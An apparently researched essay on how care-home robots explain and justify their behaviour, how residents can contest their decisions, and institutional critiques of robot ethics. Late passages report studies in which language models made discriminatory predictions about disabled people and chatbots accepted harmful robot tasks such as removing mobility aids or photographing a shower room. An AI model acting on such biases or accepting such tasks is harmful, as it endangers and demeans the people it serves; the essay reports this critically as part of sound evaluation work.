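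In Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues (2024), in *GRACE*, people's explanations correct a language model's judgement of what a robot may politely do.

The researchers used 3,000 images of simulated homes, each containing one of three robots. 9,238 people had rated, from 1 to 5, how appropriate nine actions, such as vacuuming or carrying warm food, would be in these scenes, and had given their reasons. A language model rated the same actions from a written description of each scene. A neural network then adjusted the model's ratings using the people's reasons, sorted into categories such as "crowded" or "too close".

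GPT-4o's ratings had a typical error of 1.37 points. A network that adjusted them without using any reasons reduced this to 1.21, and GRACE, which used the reasons, reached 1.09. The figures are not quite comparable, because the last two leave out scenes without usable reasons. People had also written those reasons to justify the ratings that the network had to predict, so the reasons strongly hinted at the correct ratings.

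GRACE can also work in reverse and generate possible reasons for a set of human ratings. For a scene with someone lying on a sofa, the reason it produced was that people were unavailable. This is a guess about why people gave their ratings, not a report of why a robot acted, and GRACE had not yet been tried on a robot.

GRACE could record from the resident's correction that she was available, but not that she was available while looking away. The researchers had dropped the category for whether a person faces the robot because too few people had mentioned it.

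The robot would also struggle to know when to ask the resident for a reason. It is designed to ask only in scenes where people are likely to disagree, but on this dataset the classifiers identified such scenes with 52% to 56% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Human judges scored 45%. A robot that waits until it detects disagreement may therefore never ask the resident anything.

Letting people interrupt may work better. In an experiment on human-robot collaboration, *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that feedback people volunteered was more informative about how safe they felt than feedback the system requested, although there was less of it. But to give feedback, people had to switch from their physical task to a digital one, which would be hard for someone struggling with a knife and fork. *Robots That Know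 What to Ask* (2026) explores another approach, in which a robot arm names the feature of a task it is unsure about and then asks for a demonstration. The care-home robot might say that it doesn't know what the resident means when she looks away, and let her show it.

### What happens after she objects

Suppose the resident says, "When I look away, it doesn't mean I want to be alone," and the robot replies, "I'm sorry. Thank you for telling me." That reply is compatible with three outcomes.

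| Outcome | What changes | What happens at later meals |
|---|---|---|
| A change for her only | A note in her user model | The robot stays when she looks away, but still leaves others who do |
| A change for everyone | The rule that the robot applies to all residents | The robot stays with her and with others who look away |
| An apology only | Nothing that lasts | The robot leaves her again |

She can't tell from the apology which of these has happened, because a language model can produce one whether or not the robot stores anything. Even a real change may last only until the conversation ends. To check, she should look away again on another day, preferably after the robot has restarted, and do so more than once, since the robot might stay for some unrelated reason. Someone also has to watch the robot with other people to find out whether the rule has changed for them. The care home is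 responsible for this, and its staff could act out the scene at an empty table.

The robot could make this easier by reading the correction back: "From now on I will stay when you look away. This applies only to you, and you can cancel it." If she asks the next day which rules it follows, its answer should include this one. In the system that Kasenberg and colleagues describe, that answer would be good evidence of how the robot will behave, because the planner uses the rules that the robot lists. With a robot that runs on a language model alone, she would still need to check its behaviour.

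Changing the rule only for her is the safest response to one complaint, but the next autistic resident will then have to make the same complaint. If several residents correct the same mistake, the home has reason to reconsider the rule for everyone.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

The robot in the shop can list its rules because somebody wrote them, but a foundation model contains no such list. It may have learned from millions of examples to leave people who look away, and it may compose a rule only when someone asks for one. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) note that the opacity of many AI systems makes it hard to determine what influence values have in them.

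Developers can instead tell a model which value to prioritise. *RobotValues* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small vision-language model to follow such instructions in household scenes. The researchers then used survey questions unrelated to robots to measure how far naming a value shifted the model's answers in the direction seen in people who hold that value. The score rose modestly, from 0.215 to 0.281. The test does not measure which values guide the model when nobody names one.

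According to the review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), developers commonly combine a vision-language model with a dialogue manager so the robot can explain itself briefly, ask for clarification and change its plan. This lets people correct the robot in ordinary language, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule the robot states is the one that governs its behaviour.

A hybrid design might help, with a foundation model interpreting the scene and a planner with written rules deciding what to do. The resident could then inspect the rule about uncomfortable people, but the judgement that she was uncomfortable would still come from the opaque foundation model, where the mistake occurred. Arnold and colleagues accept that some systems may not be suitable for very social settings, at least without a person present who can say with more authority what the system can do. For a care home, that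 may mean choosing a less capable robot whose rules people can read.

### Whose correction counts

Suppose another resident can't speak after a stroke and turns his head away when he wants to be left alone. If the woman's correction changes the rule for everyone, the robot will stay beside him, and he can't tell it to go. Changing the rule only for her may still affect others, since a robot that stays longer at her table reaches the next one later.

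The system that Kasenberg and colleagues describe gives each new rule priority over older ones. In a dining room with one shared list of rules, the last person to add a rule would overrule everyone else. In the shop, a user's new command to leave with everything might take priority over the ban on stealing. The researchers suggest that future versions could let only trusted users remove norms and could make some moral norms permanent.

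But if only staff count as trusted, the resident can no longer correct the robot, which was the main attraction of this approach. It seems fairer to let her change how the robot treats her, within safety limits, and to require wider agreement for rules that affect others, perhaps with the home choosing from a list of priority rules. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process that includes balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. One resident and one robot can't balance those demands between them, because most of the people concerned aren't part of the conversation.

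### A robot can agree with its user and still act wrongly

Krarup and colleagues open with the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a retired jewel thief uses his care robot to return to burglary. In their version, Frank plans a heist to impress the woman he loves, and his own principle permits the plan because impressing her has the highest utility. The robot could state that norm accurately and accept all of Frank's corrections, and still help him rob someone.

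Contrastive dialogue could make it easier for users to find a principle that permits what they already want to do. In the trolley example, the user asks whether he may pull the lever under the do-no-harm principle and is told that it is impermissible. He then asks the same question under utilitarianism, is told that it is permissible, and pulls the lever. He may have thought harder about the choice, but someone who had already made up his mind could follow the same procedure.

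The experiments on two-way alignment can't detect this kind of error. Yuan and colleagues measured how closely the scouts matched an assigned weighting, and GRACE's score depends on how closely it matches people's ratings. Neither measure shows whether the weighting or the ratings were any good.

A robot may also serve the wishes of someone other than its user. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which tested a questionnaire with 601 people, includes a scenario in which a medical care robot enforces a purchaser's health goals against the user's will. That robot is aligned with the purchaser and misaligned with the user, but we can't tell from either fact whether it should enforce the goals.

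Arnold and colleagues write that explaining a robot's action by its norms describes why it acted and isn't meant to absolve it of blame, though it might have that effect on listeners. A stated norm also gives people something to dispute. A nurse or a daughter can argue with "I leave uncomfortable people alone" in a way she can't with a pattern in a neural network. But if the daughter wants the robot to keep enforcing a diet that her mother rejects, the robot can obey only one of them, and someone else has to decide which.

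## The case that challenging a robot takes evidence and a procedure

Whoever decides between the mother and the daughter will need to know what the robot did and have a way to hear both of them. The resident also needs evidence and a procedure, because the robot's explanation gave her neither proof that it was wrong nor a way to complain. Freiesleben and colleagues make this argument most precisely. They write about loans, job applications and accusations of cheating, so their definitions don't fit a robot perfectly, but they make clear what a person would have to prove.

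### Three ways to be correct

An organisation that uses software to decide about people usually wants to know something it can't observe. A bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan, and the care home wants its robot to know whether a resident is uncomfortable. Let y = 1 if she is uncomfortable and y = 0 if she isn't. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions:

- The normatively correct decision follows the truth, so d* = y. The robot leaves if she is uncomfortable and stays if she isn't.
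- The epistemically correct decision follows the best estimate that accurate data allow. Let x stand for the true values of the features the robot uses, such as her gaze and posture, and let p(x) be the real probability that someone with those values is uncomfortable. The robot leaves if p(x) > τ, where τ is a threshold that the home has chosen.
- The actual decision is what the software does. It has only a learned estimate, p̂, and recorded values, x̃, which may contain mistakes. The robot leaves if p̂(x̃) > τ.

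Choosing the threshold is a value judgement. If it is low, the robot will often leave people who wanted help, and if it is high, the robot will often stay with people who wanted to be alone. An epistemically correct decision can still be wrong about an individual. If seven in ten people with the resident's gaze and posture are uncomfortable, leaving is epistemically correct at a threshold of 0.6, even if she is comfortable.

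"Correct" here means correct by the home's own standards. The resident might object that a robot shouldn't abandon people merely because they are uncomfortable, or that the threshold is too low. The researchers set such ethical objections aside and ask what should make an organisation reverse a decision without changing its principles. The restriction is sensible because they expect most disputes to be settled by negotiation rather than in court, and an institution that won't give up its principles may still admit it misapplied them.

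A person who challenges a decision might then establish any of four things, from the strongest to the weakest:

1. Normative contestability: the decision was wrong about her. The robot left and she was comfortable.
2. Epistemic contestability: the decision was wrong given the true values of the features.
3. Somewhere contestability: the software makes a wrong decision in some case close to hers, though perhaps not in hers.
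4. Somewhere inaccuracy: the software's estimate is off in some case close to hers, perhaps without changing any decision.

Normative and epistemic contestability give the home a reason to reverse the decision about her, but an error in a nearby case does not. Most models make such errors, and the decision about her could still be correct.

### What the usual explanations can prove

Many researchers have hoped that explanations, combined with common sense, would give people grounds for a challenge. If an applicant learns that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances, she can reply that this is absurd and the model must be faulty. Freiesleben and colleagues examine how far this reasoning holds for three common tools.

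A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a person's input that would have led to a different decision. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, feeds the model many small variations on the person's data and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. The weights in the formula suggest which features pushed the estimate up or down. An anchor is a short set of conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision in cases like that person's.

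| Tool | What the robot might say | Objection from common sense | What a sound objection proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | "If you had looked at me for half a second longer, I would have stayed." | Half a second shouldn't matter. | A wrong decision somewhere nearby |
| LIME | "Your smile raised my estimate of your discomfort." | A smile should lower it. | A wrong estimate somewhere nearby |
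| Anchors | "When someone looks away and says nothing, I leave." | Someone who holds out her knife wants help, wherever she looks. | A wrong decision somewhere nearby |

The proofs behind the last column also need technical conditions, such as LIME's formula fitting the model closely enough. And they assume the objection is right, which it may not be. For example, a bank can properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, although they are only a year apart.

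A small mathematical example, put here in terms of lending, shows why the objections prove no more than this. Suppose a bank knows only an applicant's score, x, between 0 and 1, and her chance of repaying equals her score. The bank wants to lend to people who score at least 0.5. Its model estimates the chance of repayment as 2x for scores below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for scores of 0.5 or more, so the bank approves people who score between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses everyone else.

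A model refuses a loan to an applicant with a score of 0.2, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have approved her at 0.26. She objects that such a small difference shouldn't matter. She is right, but neither score merits a loan, so the model was right to refuse her and its mistake is approving people at 0.26.

According to LIME, the model's estimate at a score of 0.6 falls as the score rises, which makes no sense. The model overestimates this applicant's chance of repaying, at 0.8 instead of 0.6, but it rightly approves her and everyone within 0.1 of her. At 0.55, the Anchor rule is that any score between 0.25 and 0.75 leads to approval. This rule is clearly too generous to someone at 0.49, but the decision at 0.55 is correct. Approved applicants have little reason to complain, but the same reasoning applies if the model's "yes" is an accusation of fraud.

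The researchers also found such oddities in models they trained on real data. One model, trained on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted her if she had asked for 38 more. This would give her good reason to distrust the model, but it wouldn't show that she was likely to repay.

### Evidence that could reverse the decision

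Instead of these explanations, Freiesleben and colleagues recommend looking for wrong input values, conflicting predictions from equally good models, and facts the model left out. To use invented numbers, suppose the care-home robot leaves whenever its estimate of the chance of discomfort exceeds 0.6, and its record for the resident's lunch shows 0.66.

One of the model's inputs records whether a person's gaze shows that she is avoiding contact. The camera software set it to "yes" when the resident looked away, but a care worker who knows her confirms that she wasn't avoiding contact. With this input corrected, the model's estimate falls to 0.41 and the decision reverses, so the robot should have stayed. To find this out, the resident or someone who helps her must be able to see the recorded values and rerun the model with different ones. The researchers call this what-if access.

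The argument assumes that the error was in the input, not the model. The home could reject the argument by doubting the model, but it would then have to explain why it lets that model decide who gets help.

Conflicting predictions provide a separate ground. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random seed, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the developer trains 20 such models by the same process on the same data. Given the original readings, 13 say leave and 7 say stay. If leaving was the correct decision, 7 of the 20 are wrong about the resident, and if staying was correct, 13 are. Either way, the estimated chance that a model from this process gets her case wrong is at least

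min(13/20, 7/20) = 0.35.

The figure is an estimate because the 20 models are only a sample of those the process could produce, and estimates from such samples are too low on average. Freiesleben and colleagues want organisations to report the figure to the people concerned. They also want the models drawn at random and without regard to the person's data, so that the home can't pick 20 that happen to agree.

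This calculation assumes that the inputs are right, but the resident's complaint about the gaze reading assumes that the model is right and the input is wrong. She therefore can't combine the two. She could offer them as alternatives, but it would be better for a reviewer to correct the reading and run all 20 models again. If nearly all of them then output "stay", the case for a reversal no longer depends on trusting one model.

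Disagreement among models is limited evidence that a decision was wrong. The smaller of two shares can't exceed one half, so the calculation alone can't show that a decision was more likely wrong than right. It seems better suited to starting a review than to settling one. Agreement also proves very little. If all 20 models were trained on data with few autistic people in it, they might all predict that the robot should leave. The minimum chance of error would then be zero, even though every model was wrong about her.

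A robot could make better use of such disagreement before it acts. If a third of the models output "stay", the robot can ask the user, "Would you like me to stay?" That takes a few seconds, whereas a bank can't find out by asking an applicant whether she will repay a loan.

The remaining kind of evidence is a fact that the model never considered. A student whom software accuses of cheating might produce her drafts and handwritten notes. The resident might point out that she had asked a care worker for help a minute before the robot arrived. The robot's decision to leave could be epistemically correct for the features it used and still be wrong once a reviewer considers the resident's request. The researchers appeal to the principle that one should use all available evidence. They prove that, if models are as accurate as their features allow, adding features never raises the expected number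 of wrong decisions. But the robot's model cannot take the new fact as input, so the review becomes a negotiation in which the resident has to persuade a person that the fact matters.

Nobody can yet observe whether a loan applicant would have repaid, so the closest she can usually get to proving that the decision about her was wrong is to point to facts it overlooked. The resident is in a better position because she knows whether she was uncomfortable, and if the reviewer believes her, she doesn't need access to the model. Records matter more when a resident's speech is impaired or when staff discount her word because she has dementia. They also matter when the dispute is about something other than feelings, such as whether the robot had a clear path to the table.

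The home or its supplier would have to pay to train extra models, answer queries and read what residents submit, and might have to reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't support challenges, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all. They also say that European data-protection law arguably already entitles people to much of this evidence.

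### Where robots strain the definitions

The definitions assume a single decision with two possible outcomes and a fixed list of features. At the table, the robot could also have waited, asked a question or fetched a care worker. Even if the resident was very probably uncomfortable, leaving might have been worse than fetching someone, and a single threshold doesn't account for that.

The list of features is a larger problem. In the worked example, the gaze reading counts as an input because the designers made it a separate entry. A foundation model that maps camera images directly to actions may have no such entry. The image is accurate, since the resident did look away, and the error is in how the model processed it. The same misreading is therefore an input error in one robot and a model error in another, and the resident can win just by correcting an entry only in the first. This favours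 designs that keep judgements about people in separate, readable entries.

What a robot does also affects what it senses next. If the robot came up quickly from behind and the resident turned her head because of that, it helped produce the reading that made it leave. Correcting the reading shows what the robot would have done at that moment, but not what would have happened if it had approached more gently, because her later behaviour would have been different too. The robot may also estimate her discomfort several times a second. If 0.66 was a brief peak after ten seconds at 0.5, it isn't obvious which estimate she should contest.

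Even what-if access is harder to provide for a robot than for a bank's model. Rerunning the bank's model requires the applicant's data, but rerunning a robot's decision may also require the robot's memory, its position and its other tasks at the time. A language model may respond differently when given the same input again. No supplier will train 20 foundation models to settle a minor complaint about lunch, although one might train 20 small classifiers that only detect discomfort.

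It may therefore make more sense to let people contest a stretch of behaviour, such as a whole visit or a month of lunches. If the robot regularly leaves the resident sooner than it leaves her neighbours, that is stronger evidence than any single estimate. But she probably won't have the records to show this, so the home would have to make the comparison.

### Which failures a counterfactual can reveal

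Huang and Grote also doubt that counterfactuals are enough, but they find more use for them, partly because they accept ethical grounds for a challenge and ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review. Suppose an applicant learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white. He doesn't have to prove that he would have been good at the job, because his race shouldn't have affected the decision. In their view, he may rely on this counterfactual even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have got him the interview.

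A counterfactual often has to be combined with other facts to support a challenge. The case of Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder, led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests in hiring for low-skill service jobs. It would help him to know that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he would also have to show that his illness had lowered his score and was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from previous jobs to support the second point. The resident is in a similar position if she is told, "If you had looked at me, I would have stayed." Anyone may look away, but if she does so because she is autistic, the explanation could be the start of a discrimination complaint.

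Counterfactuals can also show someone that a generally reliable pattern doesn't apply to them. In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would have been different if he weren't vegan. This seems reasonable, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. If he knows enough about iron, anaemia and his own condition, he can argue that he is among the small share of patients the model gets wrong. The resident needs much less expertise, because she only has to know that she sometimes looks away when she is at ease.

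Counterfactuals are a poor tool for exposing mistakes in the data. In another example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it happened to mention her debt-to-income ratio and gave a figure she could check. The bank would do better to show her its record and ask whether it is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to see the data about themselves.

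Many counterfactuals can also be true at once. The robot might have stayed if the resident had looked at it, if she had spoken, or if the next table had been empty. The home may prefer to tell her about the next table. Listing everything that might matter is also impractical. A model could reject a woman who isn't white when neither her sex nor her race alone explains the rejection, so someone has to test the combination as well. Three yes-or-no features give 7 combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

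Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to query the model several times with questions they choose. The resident could ask what the robot would have done if she had spoken, or if it had not recorded her as having dementia. The home could no longer decide which explanation she gets. This proposal is close to what-if access, although the two papers argue for it differently.

The number of queries would have to be limited, because someone who asks enough of them may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare this to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits better than anyone but can't tell which ones matter to the doctor. They suggest case workers with legal, statistical and practical knowledge, who would help people choose their questions and interpret the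 answers. In a care home, an independent advocate might be better suited to this role than a member of staff, who would be helping to build a case against her own employer.

The paper doesn't claim this is worthwhile everywhere. It also warns that people who understand a model can adapt their behaviour to it, and that already privileged people tend to be best at this. In the dining room, a resident who works out how to keep the robot beside her may get more help and leave her neighbours with less.

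### From evidence to a procedure

Evidence is of little use unless someone has to consider it. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), an early report on Lyons and colleagues' study of Australian submissions, mentions challenges through internal reviews, complaints processes, courts, tribunals and the system's own interface. Different decisions probably call for different routes. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a practical test of whether an affected person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms. It also warns that organisations can win deference with procedures that change little. An "I disagree" button on the robot's screen would be such a procedure if nobody read the messages.

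Some definitions of contestability require much more than a way to appeal. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) cites Alfrink and colleagues, who define a contestable system as one that is "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout its life. Under this definition, residents could object while the home is still deciding whether to buy a discomfort detector. Alfrink and colleagues drew up a framework of five system features and six development practices from a literature review, but *Contestable Camera Cars* notes that nobody has validated it and that it gives practitioners little guidance. Huang and Grote consider the definition too broad because it also covers justification, meaning the case for using a system at all.

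For robots, there is a more specific proposal. Ng (2026), in *Designing for Disagreement*, considers robots that run on language models and have to ration their help. If two people need a robot at once, reasonable people may disagree about whether it should serve the more urgent case, the first in the queue or the more vulnerable person. If the manufacturer builds in one rule without telling anyone, it conceals a value judgement. If users can change the rule on the spot, they may pressure one another, and people in a hurry have to settle a question that the deployer should have settled. Ng's alternative has three layers:

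1. Define: the deployer draws up a short menu of acceptable priority rules and excludes discriminatory ones.
2. Select: authorised staff choose one rule for a particular shift or place, with limits on how often they can change it.
3. Challenge: a user can contest a particular outcome and ask for a member of staff, without reopening the rule for everyone.

Ng illustrates this with a guide robot in a busy concourse between a train station and a shopping mall. At the start of a shift, staff select "urgency first". A tourist asks the robot for directions just as a distressed person reports a lost wallet. The robot turns to the distressed person and tells the tourist, "Priority mode: urgent needs first — I'll return to you next." The tourist can object by speaking, pressing a button or contacting an operator. He then gets a brief clarification and, if he wants, help from a member of staff. If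 he tries to change the rule himself, the robot replies that only station staff can do so. The robot logs the rule in force, the delay, the objection and the result.

This suits the pace of a robot's work much better than a letter and an appeal. It also lets the tourist object without giving him power over everyone else in the queue. But it deals better with disagreements about the rule than with mistakes of fact. If the robot wrongly judges that one person is distressed and another isn't, it can truthfully announce "urgent needs first", and the person it passes over won't learn of the misjudgement. Similarly, to allow a review in the dining room, a log would have to contain the gaze reading and the estimate of 0.66 as well as the rules and objections.

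Ng reports no test of the pattern and suggests experiments to compare hidden rules, announced rules, and announced rules with a way to object. She warns that people may come to accept an announced rule without question, and that some users will find it harder to object than others. For example, a resident who can't speak can't use a spoken phrase to object.

### What affected people ask for

Much of this literature consists of researchers' ideas about what people need. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, mostly in the Netherlands or Spain. Seven had little knowledge of AI, seven a moderate amount and seven a lot. In online interviews of about an hour, participants imagined that their city had accused them, rightly or wrongly, of an illegal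 holiday rental. The scenario was based on a system that Amsterdam had planned but had not put to use as of January 2024.

Each participant read a mock letter from the city containing a warning, a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and six weeks to object by telephone. They then saw an information sheet about the system. The sheet listed features that had raised their risk score, such as the street code (+3.87) and whether the report was anonymous (+2.5).

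All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The list of features didn't satisfy them. One demanded concrete reasoning and added, "Don't give me these numbers." They wanted a justification that included the rule they had supposedly broken and the proof. Those who knew little about AI mostly weren't interested in how the system worked, because they didn't see how they could use the information. Only participants with experience in AI fairness were keen to question how developers had built it.

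This is a problem for the demand for better evidence, because a resident who hears that 13 of 20 models output "leave" may find it as useless as the participants found +3.87. The figure might help an advocate, but the resident would need to be told what it implies, for instance that the robot's software could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

The participants generally preferred a human reviewer, who could listen to them and handle unclear cases. Many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, because they knew less than the city. Some thought they could challenge the system itself, as opposed to their own case, only as a group. The participants also agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes wasn't their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One said employees should contest the system's result before sending anyone a letter.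 In the dining room, the equivalent would be a care worker checking on anyone the robot leaves with uncut food, before the resident has to complain.

The participants all had university degrees, and the accusation was imaginary. Some admitted that they wouldn't have read the information sheet outside the interview. Yurrita and colleagues caution against assuming that the findings hold beyond public enforcement. A challenge would probably be harder for a care-home resident. Six weeks is too long to wait when the dispute is about today's lunch, and she depends every day on the people she would be complaining about.

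### Why people still need an explanation

A defender of explanations can accept most of this and reply that people can't challenge what they don't know about. If the robot had left silently, the resident would have had no reason to ask for its records or look for an advocate. The interviews support this reply, since everyone wanted to know why before doing anything else. Even Freiesleben and colleagues allow that signs of an error nearby can be a starting point for a challenge.

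This case also has some experimental support. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) describes a crowdsourced study in which explanations and ways to appeal both made decisions seem fairer. The study found no evidence that human oversight did, although Yurrita Semperena's later work found that human intervention has a positive effect. These results concern how fair people think a process is, and don't show that explanations help anyone get a wrong decision reversed.

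The reply is right about where a challenge begins, but starting one doesn't require an elaborate explanation. The resident needs to learn that software made a judgement about her and what that judgement was. The robot can tell everyone this in much the same words, in a form each person can see, hear or read.

In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) draw on an older distinction between nominal and effective transparency. Transparency is only nominal if people can't understand or use the information they get. They add that meaningful transparency should connect to people's lives and give them some way to act. The robot's sentence about giving the resident space is easy to understand, but it doesn't tell her what she can do if it is wrong. The robot could instead say, "I left because my software judged that you were uncomfortable. If that's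 wrong, tell me and I'll come back, or ask the duty manager to check my record today." She would then know where to complain, though the duty manager works for the home that chose the robot.

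## The case that the ethical problems lie in institutions

If a duty manager checks the record and finds that the robot misread the resident, he can send the robot back to her table. He can't retrain the model, and he may have no authority to cancel the contract or hire another care worker. Critics of the institutions behind robots think the ethical problem lies in earlier decisions about training, contracts and staffing, which the robot's explanations to residents can't reopen.

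Doğan and colleagues set out this criticism in the same paper where they argue for tailored explanations. They divide it into cognitive, epistemic and institutional levels.

### Whose behaviour and whose word count

The dining-room case illustrates the cognitive level. The robot judges the resident by what an averted gaze tends to mean in neurotypical people. Doğan and colleagues object that it treats this correlation as a psychological fact about her. They call the result cognitive ableism "under the guise of personalised adaptation". The resident gets less help than her neighbours while appearing to receive personal attention.

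The epistemic level concerns whose knowledge people take seriously. Suppose the resident says she looks away to concentrate on her knife. The home's records have a field for discomfort, which the software fills in, but no field for her account. A reviewer who treats the software's reading as data and her account as opinion has put her at a disadvantage before the review starts. Doğan and colleagues think that neurodivergent people, Indigenous people and speakers of underrepresented languages are especially likely to be disadvantaged in this way. They add that explanations written afterwards can hide a contested norm. Almost everyone approves of giving an uncomfortable person space, so hardly anyone will ask who decided what discomfort looks like.

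Any robot that responds to people needs some assumption about what a gaze means, so the criticism has to be about who chose the assumption and whether the people it fits badly can change it. The charge that an explanation hides norms applies best when the explanation has no connection with what caused the robot's behaviour.

### Tests of what language models assume

Doğan and colleagues rely on others' research for these claims and report no measurements. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues measured how the language models GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, would have a robot treat different people.

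The researchers gave each model the start of a sentence that a robot might have to complete, including a short description of a person, and computed the probability of a few fixed endings. Some robot planners choose actions in a similar way. One sentence was about whether the person would prefer the robot to stand close, at a moderate distance or far away. The researchers varied the description by gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age.

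"Autistic" was the only description for which GPT-3.5 predicted a preference for "far". If a robot had the resident's diagnosis on file and acted on this prediction, it would keep its distance from her before she had looked anywhere.

GPT-3.5 also rated blind, mute and paralysed people as untrustworthy partners for factory work, and chose sadness as the expression a robot should show them. In other tests, it had to choose which of two people to ask for help. For carrying a heavy box, its probability of choosing the nondisabled person was on average 0.98 higher than that of choosing the disabled person, where 1 is the largest possible difference. For cooking dinner, the difference was 0.67, although many of the disabilities wouldn't prevent anyone from cooking. The preference reversed when the model had to choose which hotel guest to help with luggage, and it favoured the disabled person by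 0.97.

The results don't all favor the same groups. Mistral 7B gave the box and the dinner to the disabled person about a third more often, and both models tended to assign low rescue priority to white and able-bodied people. So designers don't have a single prejudice to correct. Two robots of the same make could treat the resident quite differently because the supplier had changed the language model.

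These results call for caution because no robot moved in the tests and no disabled person took part. The researchers decided which answers counted as harmful, and their choice of "far" is debatable. Some autistic people do want more distance, and the harm comes from assuming that everyone with the label does. Developers have since replaced both models, so the figures are weak evidence about robots on sale today. A care home could still ask its supplier to run the same test on the current model.

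More specific descriptions of people sometimes produced worse answers than general ones. For instance, "trans man" and "trans woman" triggered an association with uncleanliness that "man" and "woman" did not. Azeem and colleagues call this a paradox of inclusion. It is a problem for the proposal to adapt robots to clusters of users, because a user model that records more about a person also gives the language model more labels that could trigger such associations.

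The researchers also described 31 harmful tasks to four chatbots available in December 2023 and asked whether it would be acceptable for a robot to do them. HuggingChat, which ran Llama 2, accepted ten, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Microsoft's CoPilot one. The only task all four accepted was taking away people's mobility aids without their permission. In a care home, this could happen without malice if someone told a robot to tidy the walking frames into a corner, and the residents who need them then couldn't leave the room. The robot could truthfully explain that it moved the frames because someone asked it to tidy up.

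The chatbots were better at rejecting a harm when the prompt named it than when the prompt described it. They all refused "sexual predation", but two of them accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. The researchers ran each version of the prompt only once per chatbot, so the exact counts may change if the test is repeated. They hold that a single dangerous failure makes a system unsafe, as it would for an aircraft part.

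### Someone else's job

Doğan and colleagues argue that developers can use the scale and supposed neutrality of pre-training to excuse themselves from moral responsibility. Responsibility spreads along a global supply chain while a few companies keep control of the models. Harm to disabled people, a foreseeable result of design choices, then looks like an unavoidable by-product of general-purpose technology.

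Research by Widder and Nafus, which Azeem and colleagues cite, suggests how this happens without anyone lying. They found that developers at each stage of the supply chain tend to regard fairness as important but as someone else's responsibility, with model builders and application builders each leaving it to the other. In the invented case, the model company can say that it never sold a discomfort detector, the manufacturer that it used a standard model, and the home that it followed the manual, and all three may be right. Bovens described the problem of many hands as outsiders being unable to tell who is responsible, but here the insiders don't think they are responsible either.

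Other critics direct the argument at robotics researchers. According to Doğan and colleagues, Ostrowski and colleagues examined the field of human-robot interaction using design justice, an approach concerned with who takes part in design, who benefits and who is harmed. They concluded that ethics and equity remain marginal in the field and warned that robots may benefit people other than those they are supposed to help. Winkle and colleagues propose feminist principles for robot design to draw researchers' attention to differences in power among the people around a robot.

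Those differences can matter more than anything the robot says. Winkle and Mulvihill, in work that Azeem and colleagues discuss, describe how an abusive partner could use a household robot to watch or threaten someone. An honest explanation would tell the victim that the robot is filming her because the account holder switched on monitoring, but she would still be living with the abuser.

### How an explanation can shift blame

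These critics hold that explanations are too weak to solve the problem. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that explanations can make it worse by moving blame from developers to the software and the people it affects. They write about systems that make important decisions, such as who gets medical help or a job, and explain those decisions afterwards.

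The argument starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that to blame someone is to respond to the reasons on which they acted. Software that offers reasons appears to act on them, and so appears to be something one can blame. Psychological research also suggests that people assign more blame when they think an act was intentional or that the agent could have prevented the harm. An explanation may strengthen both impressions. "I am giving you space" seems especially likely to do so, because it uses "I" and expresses a kind intention.

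This part of the argument is plausible but unproven. In the experiments that Lima and colleagues cite, people blamed software for harm whether or not it explained itself. The researchers acknowledge this and claim only that explanations may add to the blame, which they did not test. The resident can also be angry with both the robot and the manager who bought it. Explanations would protect the manager only if anger at the robot reduced anger at the manager, and the paper doesn't show that it does.

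The argument about affected people is stronger. An explanation may suggest that the person who receives it now understands the system and can control it. Lima and colleagues point out that such control is often an illusion, because knowing that a bank refused you for lack of collateral doesn't give you any collateral. Suppose the robot has told the resident, "If you look at me, I will stay." When it leaves again, her daughter may conclude that her mother knew what to do and didn't do it, even if nobody mistakes the robot for a person. People are more likely to blame the resident if the robot advises her on how to behave than if it tells her "my software may have misjudged you", which gives them a reason to check the software.

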